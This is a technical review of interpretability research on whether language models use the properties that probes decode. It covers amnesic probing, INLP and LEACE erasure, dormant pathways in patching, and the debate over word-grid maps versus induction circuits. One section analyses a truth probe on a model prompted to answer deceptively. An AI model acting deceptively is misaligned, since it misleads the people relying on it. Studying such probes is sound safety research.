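In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP to test which linguistic properties BERT uses to predict words. They deleted each property from the final hidden states, which have 768 numbers each, then had BERT predict the word at each position. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions. Before any deletion, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly.

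| Property | Directions deleted | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy, random deletion | Word accuracy, property deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Part of speech, fine | 585 | 89.5 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 264 | 92.3 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Type of name | 133 | 93.5 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

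The clearest evidence that BERT uses a property comes from coarse part-of-speech tags, since deleting them lowered its accuracy by 28 points more than deleting random directions did. For grammatical relations, INLP removed all but 30 dimensions, and deleting random directions did almost as much damage. A probe identified phrase boundaries with accuracy well above the 59% it would get by guessing, yet deleting them slightly improved BERT's predictions.

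Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between a property's probe accuracy and its importance for word prediction (p = 0.871). With only six properties, the test could have detected only a very strong correlation, and the deletions differed greatly in size. The phrase-boundary result is better evidence, because one clear case is enough to show that a decodable property can be unimportant to later layers. But this result depends on the task, because BERT's input included the word it had to predict. When the researchers masked that word, deleting phrase boundaries lowered prediction accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points, slightly more than random deletion did.

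The effect also varied widely between types of words, which the averages don't show. When words were masked, deleting the coarse tags lowered BERT's accuracy on determiners such as "the" from 82% to 17%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. Some predictions changed from function words to content words, such as from "and" to "rotate" in one sentence.

The choice of erasure method can change which layer seems to matter. *LEACE* repeats the part-of-speech experiment on BERT one layer at a time. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions without fully erasing the tags, and did the most damage at layer 6. LEACE removed 17 dimensions and did the most damage at layer 11, with only mild effects up to layer 8. Elazar and colleagues had used INLP too, but they also found the largest effect at layer 11 because they subtracted the effect of random deletion. The peak at layer 6 therefore probably reflects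 general damage.

### Refitting the probe after the deletion

Many studies delete only the probe's direction. They take a large drop in accuracy as evidence that the model uses the property, and no drop as evidence that it does not. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) trained a new probe on the edited hidden states to check whether the property was gone.

Jiang trained small networks of several types, including transformers, with four layers and hidden states of 128 numbers. In the Parity task, a network reads a string of zeros and ones and outputs at each position whether the number of ones so far is odd. In the bracket task, it outputs how deeply the current position is nested. In a third task, it combines permutations of three objects.

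Across all tasks and architectures, the new probes' accuracy was within 0.02 of the original for 58 of 60 trained networks. For a Mamba network trained on Parity, which carries a running state through the text instead of using attention, probe accuracy was 0.987 before the deletion and 0.988 after it. For a transformer on the bracket task, it was 1.000 both times.

Jiang gives the example of a hidden state that contains a binary property $y$ twice, $h=(y,y)$. If the probe uses only the first coordinate, deleting the probe's direction leaves $h'=(0,y)$. The old probe fails, but a new one can read $y$ from the second coordinate. If later layers use the first coordinate, the model fails too, and the researcher would conclude that it depends on $y$. If they use the second, the model works as before, and the researcher would conclude that it doesn't depend on $y$. Neither conclusion follows, because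 $y$ is still in the hidden state in both cases.

A probe with a penalty on large weights would weight the two identical coordinates equally, and deleting its direction would remove $y$ completely. But standardising the coordinates first can bring the problem back. If $h=(10y, y)$, the standardised coordinates are identical and get equal weights, but in the original units the probe's direction is proportional to $(0.1, 1)$. Deleting it leaves about $(9.8y, -0.98y)$, from which a new probe can still read $y$ perfectly.

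Jiang then used INLP to delete the property more thoroughly. On Parity, this removed 95% of the small transformer's above-chance accuracy, leaving it close to guessing, while deleting random subspaces of the same size removed 0.1%. According to the main text, deleting one direction had lowered the networks' accuracy by at most 4.9% on Parity and permutations. But an appendix also lists single-direction drops on Parity of 19% for Mamba and 32% for the transformer, so the difference between deleting one direction and using INLP may be smaller than the 4.9% figure suggests.

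Jiang repeated the experiment with two pretrained models, the transformer Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, after fine-tuning them on the tasks. On Parity, erasure lowered Pythia's score by 0.71 and Mamba's by 0.89, while deleting random subspaces of equal size lowered them by less than 0.03. The erasures were incomplete, since new probes still reached average accuracies of 0.54 and 0.64, with chance at 0.5. Probe accuracy fell to chance in only 4 of the 16 runs on Parity and brackets before Jiang's limit of 256 deleted directions. The results also varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.35 for Pythia. On the bracket task, deleting random subspaces lowered Pythia's score by 0.42, which makes its drop of 0.92 after erasure harder to interpret.

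After INLP removed 23 directions from a layer of one small Mamba network, a new probe for Parity scored 0.514, close to chance. The network still solved the task, so either it used a non-linear form of the property at that layer or it did not need the property there.

Jiang's experiments are strong evidence against relying on single-direction deletion, since the objection to it applies wherever a refitted probe succeeds. The evidence that models use what probes find is narrower, because it comes only from linear erasure in small models trained on formal tasks. These models learned the tasks through changes to their weights, so the results do not show what happens when a model learns a task from its prompt.

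### Taking a truth probe apart

Most of what a probe gives weight to may be irrelevant to the model, even if deleting the probe's direction changes behaviour. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) examined a probe that separates true from false statements in layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The prompts told the model to judge factual statements deceptively, answering "True" or "False". Deleting the whole probe direction changed 18.1% of the answers, so the direction affects behaviour.

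Tiwari and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features to compare what the probe reads with what affects the model's answer. The autoencoder approximates each hidden state as a sum $\sum_i f_i d_i$, where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $f_i$ is its strength in the given prompt. The probe's score is then roughly $\sum_i f_i\,(w\cdot d_i)$, where $w$ is the probe's weight vector. They ranked the features first by the size of $w\cdot d_i$, which measures how heavily the probe weights them, and then by how sensitive the model's preference for "True" over "False" is to small changes in $f_i$. The top 100 features of the two rankings had only 12 in common, though chance would give fewer than one.

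Next they subtracted groups of features from the hidden state. Subtracting 16 features that were at the top of both rankings changed 13% of the answers, and subtracting 54 changed 27%. Groups of the same sizes changed about 6% of the answers when only the probe weighted the features heavily, and 1% when the features were random. Subtracting the probe-only features changed the probe's own score much more than subtracting the shared ones did.

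The shared features had an advantage because the researchers chose them partly for their effect on the output they then measured. When the researchers ranked features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the gap was smaller. Shared features changed 12.2% of answers, and probe-only features changed 8.5%. But sensitivity alone does not explain the result, since the 16 features ranked highest for sensitivity changed only 5.4%.

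A third way of choosing features worked better than both rankings. It selected the features that contributed most to the probe's score, based on both how active they were and how heavily the probe weighted them. Removing sixteen of these features changed 17.6% of the answers. The probe therefore contained useful information about what drives the model's answers, but its weights alone were a poor guide to which features mattered.

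Removing the shared features did not make the model more honest. Of its answers to 800 statements, 86 changed from "True" to "False" and 4 changed the other way. This is partly because the model had originally answered "True" to 710 of the statements, but it also changed a larger share of its "True" answers (12%) than of its "False" answers (4%). The removal seems to have pushed the model towards "False" generally, and the share of factually correct answers fell from 40% to 33%. The study covers one main probe at one layer of one model.

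### Readable directions that barely steer

In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) added and subtracted directions instead of deleting them. They studied hierarchies such as Paris, France, Europe, and computed a vector for each parent concept. They measured accuracy as the share of hidden states whose best-matching vector belongs to the right parent. To measure causality, they took a prompt such as "Paris is part of", subtracted the vector for France from the hidden state of "Paris" at every layer and added the one for Germany. The edit counted as successful if the model then assigned Germany a higher probability than France.

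| | Locations | Research topics | Persons | Organisations | Organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, accuracy | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, causality | 0.63 | 0.14 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3 14B, accuracy | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3 14B, causality | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.12 |

For organisms, the parent concept is nearly as easy to read from Qwen3 14B as from the smaller Llama model, but edits succeed in only 12% of cases in Qwen, compared with 65% in Llama. When the researchers shuffled the parent labels, accuracy fell below 0.02 in all four models, so the readings are not an artefact of the method. On Llama 3.1 8B, edits of the same size in random directions succeeded in 0.14% of cases, compared with 56% for the concept vectors.

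The low scores show that these vectors give little control over Qwen3 14B, but the model may still use the hierarchy. Sakata and colleagues kept only relations that the models could answer correctly, so Qwen3 14B must have information about the parent, perhaps in other directions or in a non-linear form. An edit that narrows the gap between Germany and France without reversing it also counts as a failure.

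### Damage to other information

Performance may drop after erasure because the edit also removed information other than the target property. *LEACE* introduces concept scrubbing, which erases a property at every layer, starting with the first, and fits each erasure to hidden states already changed by the earlier erasures. Without any edit, LLaMA 7B needed 0.69 bits to predict each byte of text, and deleting random subspaces made no difference. After LEACE removed part-of-speech information at all layers, the model needed 1.73 bits. An older linear method, which does not adjust for correlations between coordinates, raised the figure to 3.24, which is worse than the 2.90 bits needed when predicting each token from its overall frequency alone. A researcher who used only the older method would have greatly overestimated how much the model relies on parts of speech.

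LEACE makes the smallest edit, but it cannot separate properties that are correlated in the data. If the French prompts contain more accented letters than the Spanish ones, making the averages equal removes part of that difference too, and only a better choice of prompts can prevent this.

### What linear erasure leaves behind

Equal averages for the whole data set can hide differences within parts of it. Suppose one coordinate is +1 for French greetings and −1 for Spanish ones, but −1 for French animal names and +1 for Spanish ones. If all four kinds of prompt are equally common, the coordinate averages 0 for both languages, so LEACE leaves it unchanged. A feed-forward block that also has access to the topic could still recover the language perfectly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) therefore distinguishes erasure over the whole data set from erasure within each class of the task. Ravfogel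 and colleagues had raised the same issue with biographies, where gender might still be recoverable among nurses after it was erased from the data set as a whole.

The choice of score also matters. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* notes that two classes with equal averages can still have an AUC other than 0.5. If one class has scores of −1, −1 and 2, and every score in the other is 0, both average 0, but a member of the second class outranks a member of the first two times out of three.

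Researchers have also tried to erase non-linear information, but according to *LEACE*, protecting against one family of non-linear classifiers does not protect well against others. If a model still performs well after linear erasure, it may be using non-linear information that the erasure did not remove.

### Dormant pathways

An intervention can also change behaviour through a mechanism the model does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show this with a network that has three hidden units. For an input $x$, the hidden state is $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is the third unit plus twice the second, so the network returns $x$. The first unit has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it is always 0 but would affect the output if it were not.

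Makelov and colleagues studied patching, which replaces the component of a hidden state along some direction with its value from another input. For example, the direction $v=(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ combines the first two units. Patching along $v$ from input 5 into input 1 changes the hidden state from $(1,0,1)$ to $(3,2,1)$, and the output becomes $2\cdot 2+1=5$. The network behaves as if the patch had replaced its stored input, although the third unit, which normally carries the input to the output, still contains 1.

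The same thing can happen with deletion. Removing $v$ from $(x,0,x)$ gives $(x/2, -x/2, x)$, and the output is $2\cdot(-x/2)+x=0$. Yet deleting either of the first two units would leave the output unchanged. A researcher who deleted $v$ could wrongly conclude that the network had relied on it.

Makelov and colleagues also looked for this effect in GPT-2 Small, using sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives something to someone, so the next word should be "Mary". They searched the eighth layer's feed-forward block for a direction that carries the order of the names. Patching the best direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, even though patching the entire block slightly increased it. When they kept only the part of the direction that can affect the block's output, the reduction was 13.5%. In the same test on a direction in the residual stream,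 the reduction fell only from 140.7% to 127.5%. A reduction above 100% reverses the model's average preference.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that such effects reflect how networks distribute information over many units, and that later weights normally ignore some of the variation in a hidden state. They also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak, because patching the feed-forward direction changed only 4.2% of the model's predictions. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components contribute to the answer, so one component can matter without changing the answer on its own.

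Wu and colleagues also claim that the test would reject even the third unit of the small network. When they keep only the part of that unit's direction that affects the output, patching from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5. But they leave the shortened vector unscaled, and Makelov and colleagues' definition of a patch requires a vector of length one. With the vector rescaled, the patch gives 5, and so does a patch along the corresponding part of $v$. The test therefore cannot distinguish the unit's direction from $v$ on this network.

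The result of erasing a direction depends a lot on how the researcher found it. Makelov and colleagues found theirs in GPT-2 by searching for the largest effect on the output, which favours dormant pathways. A probe is trained without using the model's output, but standardisation gives extra weight to coordinates that barely vary, and some of these may be dormant. LEACE avoids this problem. With two classes, it moves hidden states only along the difference between the class averages, so a unit with the same average in both classes keeps its value.

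### Checks for an erasure experiment

After erasing a property, researchers should first train a new probe at the same layer, using the same procedure, and report its accuracy. They should then try a non-linear probe and probes on later layers. When Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from any of BERT's first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points. If later layers can rebuild the property, erasing it once is a weak test, and researchers may have to erase it at each later layer too.

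The random control has to delete as many directions as the erasure does, and preferably ones along which the hidden states vary as much. Jiang also compares networks at a fixed 32 directions, because deleting any 100 of the 128 dimensions damaged performance on the bracket task. With 32 directions removed, erasure lowered the small transformer's score by 0.83, while random deletion lowered it by 0.04.

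To check whether they had removed only the intended property, Elazar and colleagues restored it by attaching the correct labels to the edited hidden states, then retrained the word-prediction layer. For coarse parts of speech, accuracy rose from 61.9% to 97.3%. For grammatical relations it reached only 73.8%, so the erasure had removed other information too. Retraining with labels raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points even when nothing had been erased, so accuracy could recover fully even if the erasure had removed a little other information.

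The probe and the deletion must also act on the same vector. Jiang warns that they may not at Pythia's last layer, because an edit there takes effect before the final rescaling step (also described by Yen), while the recorded hidden state comes after it. Barez and colleagues ask for results across several random seeds and data splits. Jiang's results show that this is necessary, since they vary widely between training runs.

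Experiments on in-context learning also need to compare prompts with few examples to prompts with many. In the invented figures for the line task, six more points reduced the mean error from 6.0 to 2.3. If the points help by making the slope available at a middle layer, erasing the slope there should raise the error on the longer prompts back towards 6.0 and have much less effect on the shorter ones. If the error rises equally on both, the erasure has probably damaged something the model needs for any prompt of this kind, such as its ability to handle numbers.

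## Word grids learned from context: do the hidden states do the work?

Researchers have studied one in-context task with nearly all the methods described so far. The prompt is a list of words, and the model has to work out from the list which words can follow which. As the list gets longer, the model's answers improve and its hidden states come to resemble a map of the words. Researchers have reproduced this pattern several times but disagree about whether the model needs the map to answer.

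### A walk over a grid of words

In *ICLR* (short for "in-context learning of representations"), Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed 16 common words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", at random on a 4-by-4 grid. They generated random walks, which start at one word and keep moving to a horizontal or vertical neighbour. The prompt lists the words along a walk, for example "apple bird milk sand sun plane opera", and the model should continue with a neighbour of the last word. The prompt never mentions a grid, and the words' meanings give no clue to their positions.

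The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B walks of up to about 1,400 words. They measured accuracy as the total probability the model assigned to valid neighbours. They also averaged each word's hidden states at one layer over the last 50 words of the walk, and plotted the 16 averages along their first two principal components. After 1,400 words, the averages at layer 26 formed a slightly distorted grid with neighbouring words side by side. Rings and hexagonal lattices of words gave similar results.

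To measure this, Park and colleagues used the *Dirichlet energy*. If $h_i$ is the average hidden state for word $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 for neighbours and 0 for all other pairs, the energy is

$$E = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\lVert h_i - h_j\rVert^2 .$$

The energy is low when neighbours have similar hidden states. It would also be zero if all 16 averages were identical, but the plots show that they differ. The energy fell as the walk got longer and reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise steeply. Park and colleagues concluded that the reorganisation of the hidden states "allows the model to perform well".

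The timing fits this conclusion, but also fits a common cause, such as a component that both shapes the averages and helps find the answer.

The researchers considered the simpler explanation that the model copies neighbours it has already seen. They calculated how accurate a model would be if it always answered correctly for words that had appeared in the prompt and never for the others. For a ring of 50 words, this model would reach 87% after 100 random draws. Llama's accuracy instead rose slowly at first and then faster, which rules out perfect copying after a single appearance. But a model could well start slowly if it copies imperfectly and needs several appearances before it stops predicting words as it would in ordinary English text.

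Another of their experiments shows that the model can predict well even when the map doesn't dominate its hidden states. When the researchers put the days of the week on a ring in scrambled order, the first two principal components still showed the ordinary order of the week, and the new ring appeared only in the third and fourth. With enough context, the model nevertheless predicted neighbours on the new ring well.

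In an appendix, Park and colleagues also intervened on the map by changing the last word's hidden state so that its first two principal components matched those of another word. They then checked whether the model's top prediction was a neighbour of that other word. On the grid, it was in 57% of cases, or 68% when they matched three components, compared with 17% without any change. They describe the method as rudimentary and conclude that the components have some causal effect on the predictions but don't fully explain them.

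This intervention can't separate the effect of a word's place on the map from the effect of its identity, because each word has its own place. Moving "apple" to the coordinates of "rock" may just make later layers treat the current word as "rock" and retrieve whatever followed "rock" earlier. The experiment shows that later layers use the coordinates, but not that they use the distances between words.

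### How an induction circuit finds a neighbour

Arditi (2026), in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, proposes that the model solves the task with a well-known mechanism that needs no map. An induction circuit applies the rule "if B followed A before, predict B after A". It consists of two kinds of attention heads in different layers. Suppose the walk contained "apple bird" and has now returned to "apple":

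1. A *previous-token head* has copied information from each word to the word after it. The hidden state at the earlier "bird" therefore contains both "bird" and the fact that "apple" came before it.
2. At the new "apple", an *induction head* in a later layer gives high attention scores to positions whose previous word matches the current word. The earlier "bird" is one of them.
3. The induction head copies "bird" from that position into the current hidden state, which raises the probability of "bird" as the next word.

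Consecutive words in a walk are always neighbours, so every word the circuit retrieves is a valid answer. If "apple" was sometimes followed by "bird" and sometimes by "house", the head can divide its attention between them. The grid has 24 pairs of neighbours, so a walk of 1,400 words contains each pair about 58 times on average, which gives the circuit many examples to copy from.

Arditi looked for the heads by running the model on random sequences of 32 tokens, each repeated once. During the repetition, an induction head attends to the token that followed the current token the first time. Arditi ranked all 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B by how strongly they do this, and separately by how much they attend to the preceding token. Arditi then set the outputs of the top heads to zero while the model processed the walks.

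| Heads removed | Approximate accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.90 |
| 32 random heads | 0.85 |
| Top 4 induction heads | 0.60 |
| Top 32 induction heads | 0.40 |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | below 0.60 |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | 0.30 |

Guessing evenly among the 16 words would give an accuracy of 0.19. Both kinds of heads clearly matter much more than random ones, but the ablations don't support Arditi's claim in the conference abstract that induction circuits can "fully" explain the performance. Without the top 32 induction heads, accuracy was still twice the chance level and kept rising with longer walks. Weaker induction heads may account for the remaining accuracy, or the model may have another way to solve the task. As with deleted directions, some of the damage may also come from setting outputs to zero, which is an unusual value for them. Random heads only partly control for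 this, because their normal outputs may be smaller.

Removing the top 32 induction heads lowered accuracy to 0.40, but the averages still formed a grid, so a clear map is not enough for good answers. The map could still be necessary, since the induction heads might be the components that use it. Removing the top 32 previous-token heads destroyed the grid and reduced accuracy the most. These heads therefore help produce both the map and the correct answers, and this shared cause is enough to explain why the two improve together.

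### Mixing neighbours produces a map

Arditi attributes the map to previous-token heads, which add information about the preceding word to each word's hidden state. In a random walk, the preceding word is always a neighbour on the grid, so averaging a word's hidden states over many occurrences mixes its own vector with those of its neighbours.

A ring of four words A, B, C and D is enough to show the effect. Give them the vectors $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, each of length one and at right angles to the others. All cosines between different words are then 0, and nothing in the vectors indicates the order of the ring. Half the time A follows B, and half the time it follows D, so with mixing its average is

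$$\tilde a = a + \tfrac12(b+d).$$

Likewise $\tilde b = b + \tfrac12(a+c)$ and $\tilde c = c + \tfrac12(b+d)$. Each vector has a squared length of $1+\tfrac14+\tfrac14=\tfrac32$. For the neighbours A and B, the dot product is $\tilde a\cdot\tilde b=\tfrac12+\tfrac12=1$, so the cosine is $1/\tfrac32=\tfrac23$. For the opposite words A and C, the dot product is $\tilde a\cdot\tilde c=\tfrac14+\tfrac14=\tfrac12$, so the cosine is $\tfrac13$.

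The Dirichlet energy, which sums the squared distances between neighbouring words, also falls. Mixing reduces the squared distance between neighbours from 2 to 1 and leaves it at 2 for opposite words. Dividing the energy by the sum of squared distances over all pairs removes the effect of scale, and the result falls from $\tfrac23$ to $\tfrac12$.

The principal components even show a perfect map. The mean of the four mixed vectors is $\tfrac12(a+b+c+d)$, and subtracting it leaves

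$$\tfrac12(a-c),\quad \tfrac12(b-d),\quad \tfrac12(c-a),\quad \tfrac12(d-b)$$

for A, B, C and D. These are the corners of a square, in the order of the ring. Before mixing, the variance was the same in all three directions in which the words differed, so no plane stood out. Copying the previous word and averaging has produced a map, although no step in the calculation uses one.

Arditi did the same for the 4-by-4 grid. After one round of mixing with their neighbours, 16 random vectors of 4,096 numbers formed a clear grid in the plot. Individual hidden states from Llama also fit the explanation. The hidden state for "math" tended to lie between the average for "math" and the average for the word before it, whether that word was "plane" or "egg".

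This shows that a map could arise as a by-product, and the results of ablating previous-token heads make it likely that much of Llama's map does arise from those heads' output. Later layers could still use a map that arises this way, so we can't tell from its origin whether they do.

### Why the grid appears late

Arditi mentions several limits of this explanation. A real attention head cannot add the previous word's vector unchanged, because its matrices compress the vector first. The calculation also uses one mixing step, whereas the model has many heads and layers. Previous-token heads work from the start of the prompt, so if they alone produced the grid, it should appear much earlier than it does. The averaging can't explain the delay, because Park and colleagues averaged over the last 50 words whether the walk had 200 words or 1,400.

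Yang, Tanaka and Hu (2025) offer a possible reason in *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations*. Yang and Tanaka also worked on the original study. The paper analyses a simplified transformer in which each word attends to four kinds of positions: earlier occurrences of itself, earlier occurrences of its neighbours, all earlier words, and the first token. These patterns accounted for more than 70% of the attention connections in the real model.

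In a short walk, a word may appear next to some of its neighbours often and others hardly at all. In a longer walk, these frequencies even out, and each word's hidden states settle around a stable average. Each layer then mixes the neighbours' hidden states again. Repeated mixing weakens differences that change sharply from one neighbour to the next. It preserves differences that vary smoothly across the grid, such as from left to right or top to bottom, and these are the coordinates of the map.

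Park and colleagues had suggested that the model internally minimises the energy. In the new account, low energy is only a consequence of the repeated mixing. The energy of the smoothest components grew from layer to layer while the total fell. However, the theory takes the attention patterns as given and does not explain how the model uses the resulting map.

The map explanation does predict that the model should tolerate errors in the walk. When the researchers replaced 1% of the steps with jumps to random words, the model eventually stopped predicting invalid steps. An induction circuit could do the same if it gives more weight to the successors that appeared most often in the walk, so this result isn't evidence for the map over copying.

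### Deleting the map

In *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, Ransome (2026) tested whether the map is only a by-product, in which case deleting it should not hurt Llama-3.1-8B's answers. Ransome used ten walks over the same arrangement of words to find three directions that captured most of the map, then removed them from the hidden states while the model processed new walks. Accuracy fell from 89.4% to 69.5%. Removing three random directions instead gave 89.7%.

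Ransome concludes that the map is a significant part of how the previous-token heads help the model. However, induction heads could produce the same result without using the map, because the deleted directions probably also contain the information that these heads compare.

In the ring of four words, for example, the hidden state at A after B is $a+b$ in the simplest case. Removing the plane of the map, which $a-c$ and $b-d$ span, leaves

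$$a+b-\tfrac12(a-c)-\tfrac12(b-d)=\tfrac12(a+b+c+d).$$

The result is the same for every word and every possible previous word. An induction head would no longer have the information to identify the current word or the word before any earlier position, so it would fail even though it never uses distances on the map. In Llama, three directions hold only part of the information that distinguishes 16 words, so we would expect partial damage, as Ransome found.

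Removing three random directions out of 4,096 is a weak control, because they contain almost no information about the words. A better control would remove three directions that distinguish the words about equally well but do not encode their places on the grid.

Ransome also combined the deletion with head ablations. Without the top 32 previous-token heads, accuracy was 28%, and deleting the three directions as well reduced it to 20%, close to chance. According to Arditi's plots, the grid has already disappeared without those heads. The further drop therefore suggests that the three directions contain something useful besides the grid, and the identity of the current word is an obvious candidate. (A trace of the grid too weak to see in the plot is another.)

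### Neighbours that the walk never showed

Copying and map-reading lead to different predictions about words that are neighbours on the grid but have never appeared next to each other in the prompt. An induction circuit can't retrieve a step that isn't in the prompt, but a model with a map of the grid could still identify the two words as neighbours.

In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) attempt such a test with walks over a grid and walks over a ring. They paired 200 grid prompts with 200 ring prompts that ended on the same word, and copied the hidden state at that word from the grid run into the ring run. This transferred 60% of the grid run's preference for grid neighbours at layer 16, and 99% at layer 30. In late layers, copying the state also shifted the model's predictions toward grid neighbours that never appeared next to the current word in the ring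 prompt. They take this as evidence against pure copying of observed steps, and propose that the model uses both induction circuits and a representation of the overall structure.

But the copied hidden state came from a 1,400-token grid prompt, where those neighbours had almost certainly appeared together many times. Induction heads could have found the answer there, and the late hidden state would then carry it into the other run. To test the map, the researchers would have to withhold the pair from the grid prompt too.

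They also added the average difference between grid and ring hidden states to ring prompts. This reproduced 45% of the contrast between the two kinds of prompt, while random directions and directions from shuffled labels had almost no effect. So some general difference between the two conditions influences the predictions. But adding this difference had much less effect on the neighbours that the ring prompt never showed, which is where a map should help most.

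One of their measurements also fits poorly with the idea that the map gets clearer with longer walks. The normalised Dirichlet energy rose from 0.785 with short walks to 0.828 with long ones, and by their definition a lower value means neighbours are closer together.

### A map that the model can't apply

Another way to test for more than copying is to ask the model for something other than the next step. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) calls a representation *inert* if it can be decoded but plays no causal role in the response, and *flexibly deployable* if the model can also use it for tasks other than the one that gave rise to it. The paper tests three Gemma 3 models and OLMo-2-13B on grids and lines of 16 and 25 words.

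The first experiment changed only where the walk appeared. In one condition, it was at the start of the model's own reply, and the model had to continue it. In the other, it was in the user's message, with an instruction to give the next word. The models reliably chose a valid neighbour when continuing the walk but struggled when following the instruction, even with longer walks. The map was about equally clear in both conditions, though slightly clearer when the walk was in the user's message.

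This is what one would expect from an induction circuit. When the model continues a walk, the current token is a grid word, and the circuit can match it to earlier occurrences. After a user's message, the current token is part of the formatting that separates the message from the reply, and no grid word in the walk follows an earlier copy of that token. The failure is harder to explain if the model uses the map to answer. The model might still use the map, though, and fail because it can't keep track of its current place on the map past the formatting tokens.

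In the second experiment, the prompt contained a walk followed by examples of a rule, such as "two steps down". For that rule, each example paired a word with the word two rows below it. The model then had to apply the rule to a new word. The walk never moved two rows in one step, so the model couldn't get the answer by copying a single step from the walk.

All four models did badly. On the 4-by-4 grid they scored about 40% for rules of one and two steps, which may not require a map. For the one-step rule, picking at random among the neighbours seen in the walk would give 33%.

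The two-step rule also allows a shortcut. Only the eight words in the top two rows have a word two rows below them, and their answers are the eight words in the bottom two rows. The six examples in the prompt use 12 of the 16 words and the question uses another, which leaves three words, including the answer. A model that picked at random from the unused words would be right a third of the time without any information about the grid.

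Lepori and colleagues then tested whether learning the rule was the main obstacle. They replaced the walk with an explicit list of each word's coordinates and kept the examples. Accuracy rose sharply, and some models exceeded 75% on the 4-by-4 grid, so learning the rule was not the main obstacle. But the control also makes the task easier, because a model can look up coordinates in the text instead of inferring them from a walk.

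The map was also less clear in the hidden states of the example words than in those of the same words in the walk, so the models had not fully carried the layout over to the part of the prompt where the task required it. The researchers conclude that the representations are largely inert. They did not intervene on the hidden states, so the models may have made weak or partial use of the map, but not enough to solve a simple task.

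Four reasoning models from 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5, did better when the words were on a line. They could write out long chains of reasoning before answering, and some applied the rules fairly well, but their accuracy dropped sharply on grids. With explicit coordinates, both Gemini models answered almost perfectly. When asked to describe the structure behind a walk, the models usually mentioned a grid of the right size, though the grading did not check whether they had put the words in the right places. Their hidden states are not public, so the experiment can't show whether they failed to form a map or failed to use it.

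### Better answers from an equally clear map

Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) improved performance on this kind of task in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*. One of the colleagues is Core Francisco Park, the first author of the original grid study. The team put up to 32 complete demonstrations before the question, each with its own walk, its own examples of the rule "two steps right" and the correct answer. The demonstrations used the same kind of grid but arranged the words differently, so the model couldn't copy the answer from them.

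All three Qwen3 models became more accurate with more demonstrations on all five kinds of graph. But a linear probe that predicted which words were neighbours stayed about equally accurate, and the Dirichlet energy hardly changed. In this experiment, then, the answers can't have improved because the map became easier to decode.

The map did move to other directions in the hidden states. Probes trained on prompts with demonstrations failed on prompts without them. To see whether the model also used the map more when it had demonstrations, the researchers erased the map from the hidden states of the walk in 20 rounds, much as INLP does. They compared the damage with the damage from deleting random subspaces of the same dimension, scaled so that each hidden state changed by the same amount. The extra damage from deleting the map was larger when the prompt contained demonstrations.

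This is better evidence that the model uses the map than Ransome's deletion, because the control matches the size of the change and the answer is not a step that the walk has shown. But the deleted directions may again contain information about the current and previous words, which the model would need to solve the task by any method, including two successive look-ups. The researchers describe the use of the map as partial, and note that the demonstrations also help in other ways, for instance by teaching the model to eliminate candidates.

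### Subspaces that predictions depend on

In a different kind of task, predictions depend much more clearly on the hidden states. In *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1 70B descriptions such as "Earth's natural satellite" and asked for the word described, in this case "moon". Accuracy rose from 75% with one solved example to 88% with 24.

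The researchers used the hidden states of the last prompt token to look for a subspace that the middle and late layers share. They then corrupted the descriptions in the examples, which lowered the probability of the right word, and restored only the part of the hidden state in that subspace. Near layer 40, this recovered 91% of the lost log-probability. It recovered 88% when they corrupted the example answers and 98% when they corrupted the question. Random subspaces of the same dimension recovered far less.

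Keeping only this subspace preserved nearly all of the original performance in most layers. Deleting it at the most sensitive layers reduced the log-probability of the right word by more than 1, leaving the word with less than 37% of its original probability. However, performance did not collapse, and deletion did less damage when the prompt contained more examples. The researchers infer that the model has other ways to reach the answer.

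These results are compatible with those of Lepori and colleagues. Llama already learned in training to associate the moon with its description, and the examples mainly show what kind of answer the prompt calls for. With the word grid, the model has to get every relation from the prompt. Another difference is that the grid appears in averages over the words of the walk, which later layers may not use, whereas Xu and colleagues intervened at the token from which the model produces its answer, where a large effect is less surprising.

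It is also unclear what the subspace contains. The model may have largely settled on "moon" by layer 40, in which case restoring the subspace would restore the answer itself. In a further test, the researchers took the difference between two concepts under one set of examples, adapted it to another set, and added it there. This moved the prediction towards the intended concept, so the relations between concepts are similar across prompts and affect the output. But these may be relations between possible answers, rather than a structure the model uses to infer the answer.

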